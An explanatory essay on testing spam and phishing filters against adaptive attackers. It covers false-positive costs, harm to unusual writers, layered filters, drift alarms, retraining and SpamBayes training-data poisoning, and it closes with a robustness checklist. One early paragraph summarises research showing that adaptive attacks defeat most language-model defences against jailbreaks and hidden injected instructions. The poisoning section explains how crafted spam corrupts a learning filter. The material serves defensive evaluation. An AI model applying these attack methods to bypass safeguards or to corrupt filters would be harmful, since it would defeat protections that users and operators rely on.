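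Researchers learned to test their defences against attackers who adapt, but often didn't try hard enough to break them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports breaking 13 defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken them all. By 2025, Carlini and colleagues had counted more than thirty published defences that later work had shown to be ineffective.

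The same thing then happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences meant to stop people from extracting harmful answers or slipping hidden instructions to a model. They used several kinds of automated search and a public contest with more than 500 participants. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that draw the model's attention back to its real task had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive search got past both more than 95% of the time.

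Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all. Bulk spammers have limited budgets, so anyone testing a spam filter should also record how many test messages and hours the attack took, and whether people could still read the altered messages. A defence that takes a week of expert work to break may be good enough against bulk spam.

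In 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks* argued that adaptive attacks couldn't be automated. That is no longer quite true. By March 2025, AI agents were breaking some image defences on their own, and they have improved greatly since. A builder can now have an agent attack every new version of a filter, and have human experts look for what the agent misses.

### What a tenth of a point costs

Suppose a company receives a million messages a day and 40% of them are spam. A new defence raises recall on disguised spam by 30 points, leaves recall on plain spam unchanged, and raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. It wrongly flags 600 more legitimate messages a day, and how much more spam it catches depends on how much of the spam is disguised.

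| Spam as a share of all mail | Disguised share of spam | Extra legitimate messages lost | Extra spam caught | Spam caught per message lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 600 | 24,000 | 40 |
| 40% | 5% | 600 | 6,000 | 10 |
| 40% | 1% | 600 | 1,200 | 2 |
| 4% | 5% | 960 | 600 | 0.6 |

If losing a legitimate message is ten times as bad as missing a spam message, the weight Dalvi and colleagues used, the defence breaks even when 5% of spam is disguised. The usual break-even share assumes equal false positive rates, so it would have left out the extra legitimate messages lost. The last row could describe a company whose email provider has already removed most of the spam, where the same defence blocks more good messages than bad ones. It might still be worthwhile if the extra 600 bad messages it blocks were attempts to divert large payments.

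Dalton and colleagues measured how the proportion of phishing pages in a test affects the reliability of a detector's warnings. They set each detector to catch 90% of the phishing pages. When 24% of all pages were phishing, 97% of the best detector's warnings were correct. This fell to 54% when 1% of pages were phishing, and to 9% when 0.05% were, or about ten false alarms for every real one. These figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged less than 1% of legitimate pages in every case, so the detector itself hadn't become less accurate. Many published tests use equal numbers of phishing and legitimate pages, which makes false alarms look like a much smaller share of warnings than they would be in use.

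### Whose messages get blocked

The 600 lost messages won't be spread evenly across senders. A defence against disguised text tends to flag anything that looks disguised, including legitimate mail from people who mix alphabets, write in dialect or make many typing errors. If these people send 2% of the company's legitimate mail and all the extra errors fall on them, they lose 600 of their 12,000 daily messages. That raises their false positive rate by 5 percentage points but the company's average by only 0.1.

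Measured error rates for such writers are hard to find, because researchers who test these defences usually report one false positive rate for everybody. The closest evidence is in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, where converting look-alike letters made some detectors of AI-written text mislabel more human writing. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that their tokeniser handles only English, so their text classifier's false positive rate of 1.2% reveals little about mail in other languages.

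A builder can fill this gap with a fairly small sample of legitimate messages from each group, collected with the writers' permission. If the filter flags none of 300 messages, the group's false positive rate is probably below 1%. A sample this size is far too small to measure the overall rate precisely, but it would reveal a rise of 5 percentage points.

A classifier that detects disguised words can harm people in repressive countries who use them to escape surveillance or removal, and the false positive rate doesn't measure this harm. If a government orders a platform to delete posts about a protest, a classifier that recognises a misspelled "protest" is working as intended, and higher recall harms the writer. Bhalerao and colleagues raise this concern but give no error rates for these people. A better test wouldn't resolve the problem, so the builder has to decide who may use the classifier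 and for what.

A filter for ordinary spam could require a second sign besides odd characters, such as a suspicious link or an unfamiliar sender, before blocking a message, so that honest writers aren't blocked for their characters alone. It could move doubtful messages to a spam folder, where the recipient can still find them. Some disguised spam will get through as a result.

### Layers, alarms and temporary rules

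Misspelling a word doesn't improve a sender's reputation or hide a bad link, so a filter is safer if separate layers judge the sender, the links and the content. Layers that didn't depend on the hidden characters caught over 99% of the 2026 loan emails. The layers need to use different evidence, though. If three layers each miss 20% of bad messages independently, only 0.8% get past all three, but if they all read the same misspelled text, they may miss the same 20%.

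Ismail and colleagues found that taking a weighted average of the filter's layers dilutes strong evidence from any one of them. A message with a certainly malicious link but clean text and an ordinary sender gets an average risk of about 39 out of 100. They instead combine the layers with the rule that Jorgensen and colleagues applied to segments of a message, so a high score from one layer is enough to flag the message.

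However, one poorly designed layer can make the combined system much worse. When the text layer estimated the chance that a message was phishing, the system caught 88.1% of phishing and wrongly flagged 0.5% of other mail. When the layer instead estimated the chance that a message was not legitimate, the system caught 89.8% of phishing but wrongly flagged 4.4% of other mail, mostly because it classified ordinary spam as phishing. These figures are preliminary because simple stand-ins replaced the real link and sender layers.

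Once the filter is in use, its operators need to notice new disguises quickly. They can count how often each kind of character appears inside words and compare each day's counts with those from the same weekday in recent weeks. Comparing Monday with Sunday would produce an alarm every week if a sender sends nothing on Sundays. Counting all characters, rather than a list of suspicious ones, would also catch tricks that nobody has written a signature for. Some alarms will have harmless causes. For example, the English and Scottish flag emoji contain tag characters, so a football tournament could set off an alarm if the operators haven't excluded those flags from the count.

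When an alarm turns out to be an attack, a rule can stop it the same day. For the loan campaign, Microsoft suggests a rule that combines the invisible characters with the pattern in the senders' finance-themed names. It also found that about 98.5% of the messages shared a pattern in the technical sender address, which recipients don't normally see. Operators should track several such patterns, because attackers may drop one and keep the others.

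Retraining comes later, once there are enough labelled examples and the builders have limited the weight of any one campaign. Some disguises can be handled without retraining. Ismail and colleagues add a cleaning step for each new way of encoding text, without changing the model. They also keep a list of 12 disguises and apply each to phishing messages that the filter already catches. A new version of the filter fails the test if any disguised copy gets through. Theirs let none through, though they had written both the disguises and the cleaning steps. The list is most useful for checking that an update doesn't let old disguises through again.

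Rules and defences accumulate, and some eventually do more harm than good. Ismail and colleagues deleted a rule that gave extra credit to links on well-established websites after tracing about 80 missed phishing links per test run to it. Operators can check each defence by running the filter with and without it on the same mail, then comparing the spam caught, the legitimate mail blocked and the computing time. A defence that catches nothing may still be deterring spammers, who could return to the old trick once it is gone. If operators want to retire a defence, it is safer to stop it from blocking mail but keep counting what it would have caught. Deleting invisible characters takes so little computing that there is seldom a reason to stop.

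### How far retraining alone protects

Frequent retraining might frustrate attackers even if the new training data contains no attacks, because the model keeps changing. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested this in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, using programs that look for attacks in network traffic. They gave the attacker full knowledge of each detector on one day, then retrained the detectors daily on ordinary data. The table shows the detectors' accuracy under one of the three attacks tested, which follows the gradient in repeated small steps.

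| Detector | No attack | Attacker's knowledge is current | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Linear model | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

One day's retraining undid most of the damage. The fully connected network had missed almost none of the malicious traffic before the attack, but still missed 10% after one day and 14% after two.

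The experiment covered only three days, and the attacker changed the detectors' input numbers directly instead of altering real traffic. The attacker also prepared for one version of the model. Retraining Gmail's attachment router barely slowed an attacker who had prepared on many substitute models.

elShehaby and Matrawy note that retraining most likely won't affect blind changes, which are made without any knowledge of the model. For a spam filter, this is the more important limit, since a spammer who writes "fundnig" on a hunch is making a blind change. The retrained filter will recognise the change only if the new training data includes it, as when Lowd and Meek restored their filters by retraining on padded spam.

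### When the feedback is poisoned

If a filter learns from incoming mail, attackers can use that mail to change it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed this with SpamBayes in their 2008 paper *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. The attacker sends emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words, the company correctly labels them as spam, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam. It then blocks so much legitimate mail that people switch it off, which lets spam through.

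SpamBayes scores a word by comparing the share of spam messages that contain it with the share of legitimate ones:

score = spam share / (spam share + legitimate share)

Suppose the training data has 5,000 messages of each kind, and "invoice" appears in 10 spam and 50 legitimate messages. Its score is 0.17, which suggests legitimate mail. If the attacker adds 101 emails that all contain the word, it appears in 111 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.69. (This leaves out the slight adjustment SpamBayes makes to the scores of rare words.) The scores of very common words hardly change, but the attack turns thousands of rarer words from signs of legitimate mail into signs of spam.

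Adding 101 attack emails to 10,000 training messages was enough to make SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack emails were only 1% of the messages but a much larger share of the text. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many tokens as all the original mail. A limit on message length would stop this crude version of the attack, though an attacker could spread the words over more emails.

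A subtler attack targets one future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker fills spam with words likely to appear in the bid. With 300 such emails added to a 5,000-message inbox, an attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. Nelson and colleagues tried only 20 targets, so the 60% figure is rough.

Their better defence trains a small filter with and without each new message and discards the message if including it causes many more errors on legitimate mail. It caught every one of the word-list emails and rejected no ordinary spam. It didn't work against the targeted attack, because that attack's damage appears only when the bid arrives. They also tried adjusting the thresholds automatically, which saved most legitimate mail but labelled almost all spam "unsure".

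A large provider wouldn't have time to test every message this way, but it could test messages in batches from the same sender or campaign. It can also limit how much any one source contributes to training and check each retrained filter on a fixed set of legitimate mail that outsiders can't influence. If false positives rise sharply, the provider can keep using the previous version while staff look for the cause.

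### A checklist for claims of robustness

A buyer can put these questions to a vendor, and a reader can put them to a paper.

| Question | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| What could the attacker change, know and try? | The claim is "robust to attacks", with no limits stated |
| Was the test mail newer than the training mail, and was the threshold already fixed? | A random split, or messages without dates |
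| Could one campaign appear in both training and test? | Near-perfect results and no mention of duplicates |
| Which attack types were absent from training? | The same list supplied the defence and the test |
| What is recall on plain and on attacked mail, at what false positive rate? | One accuracy figure for everything |
| How many legitimate messages were in the test, and who wrote them? | A few hundred messages, or one company's old mail |
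| What is the percentage a percentage of? | "38% better", when the 38% refers to spam the old filter missed |
| Who tried to break the defence, and for how long? | Only standard attack programs, run with default settings |
| What did each layer catch by itself? | A 99% catch rate for the whole product, offered as proof that one layer works |
| How common must attacks be for the defence to pay? | No figure for what it costs on ordinary mail |
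| Who can influence the training data? | User reports go straight into the next version |
| How will anyone know when the defence stops working? | No regular test and no way to return to an older version |
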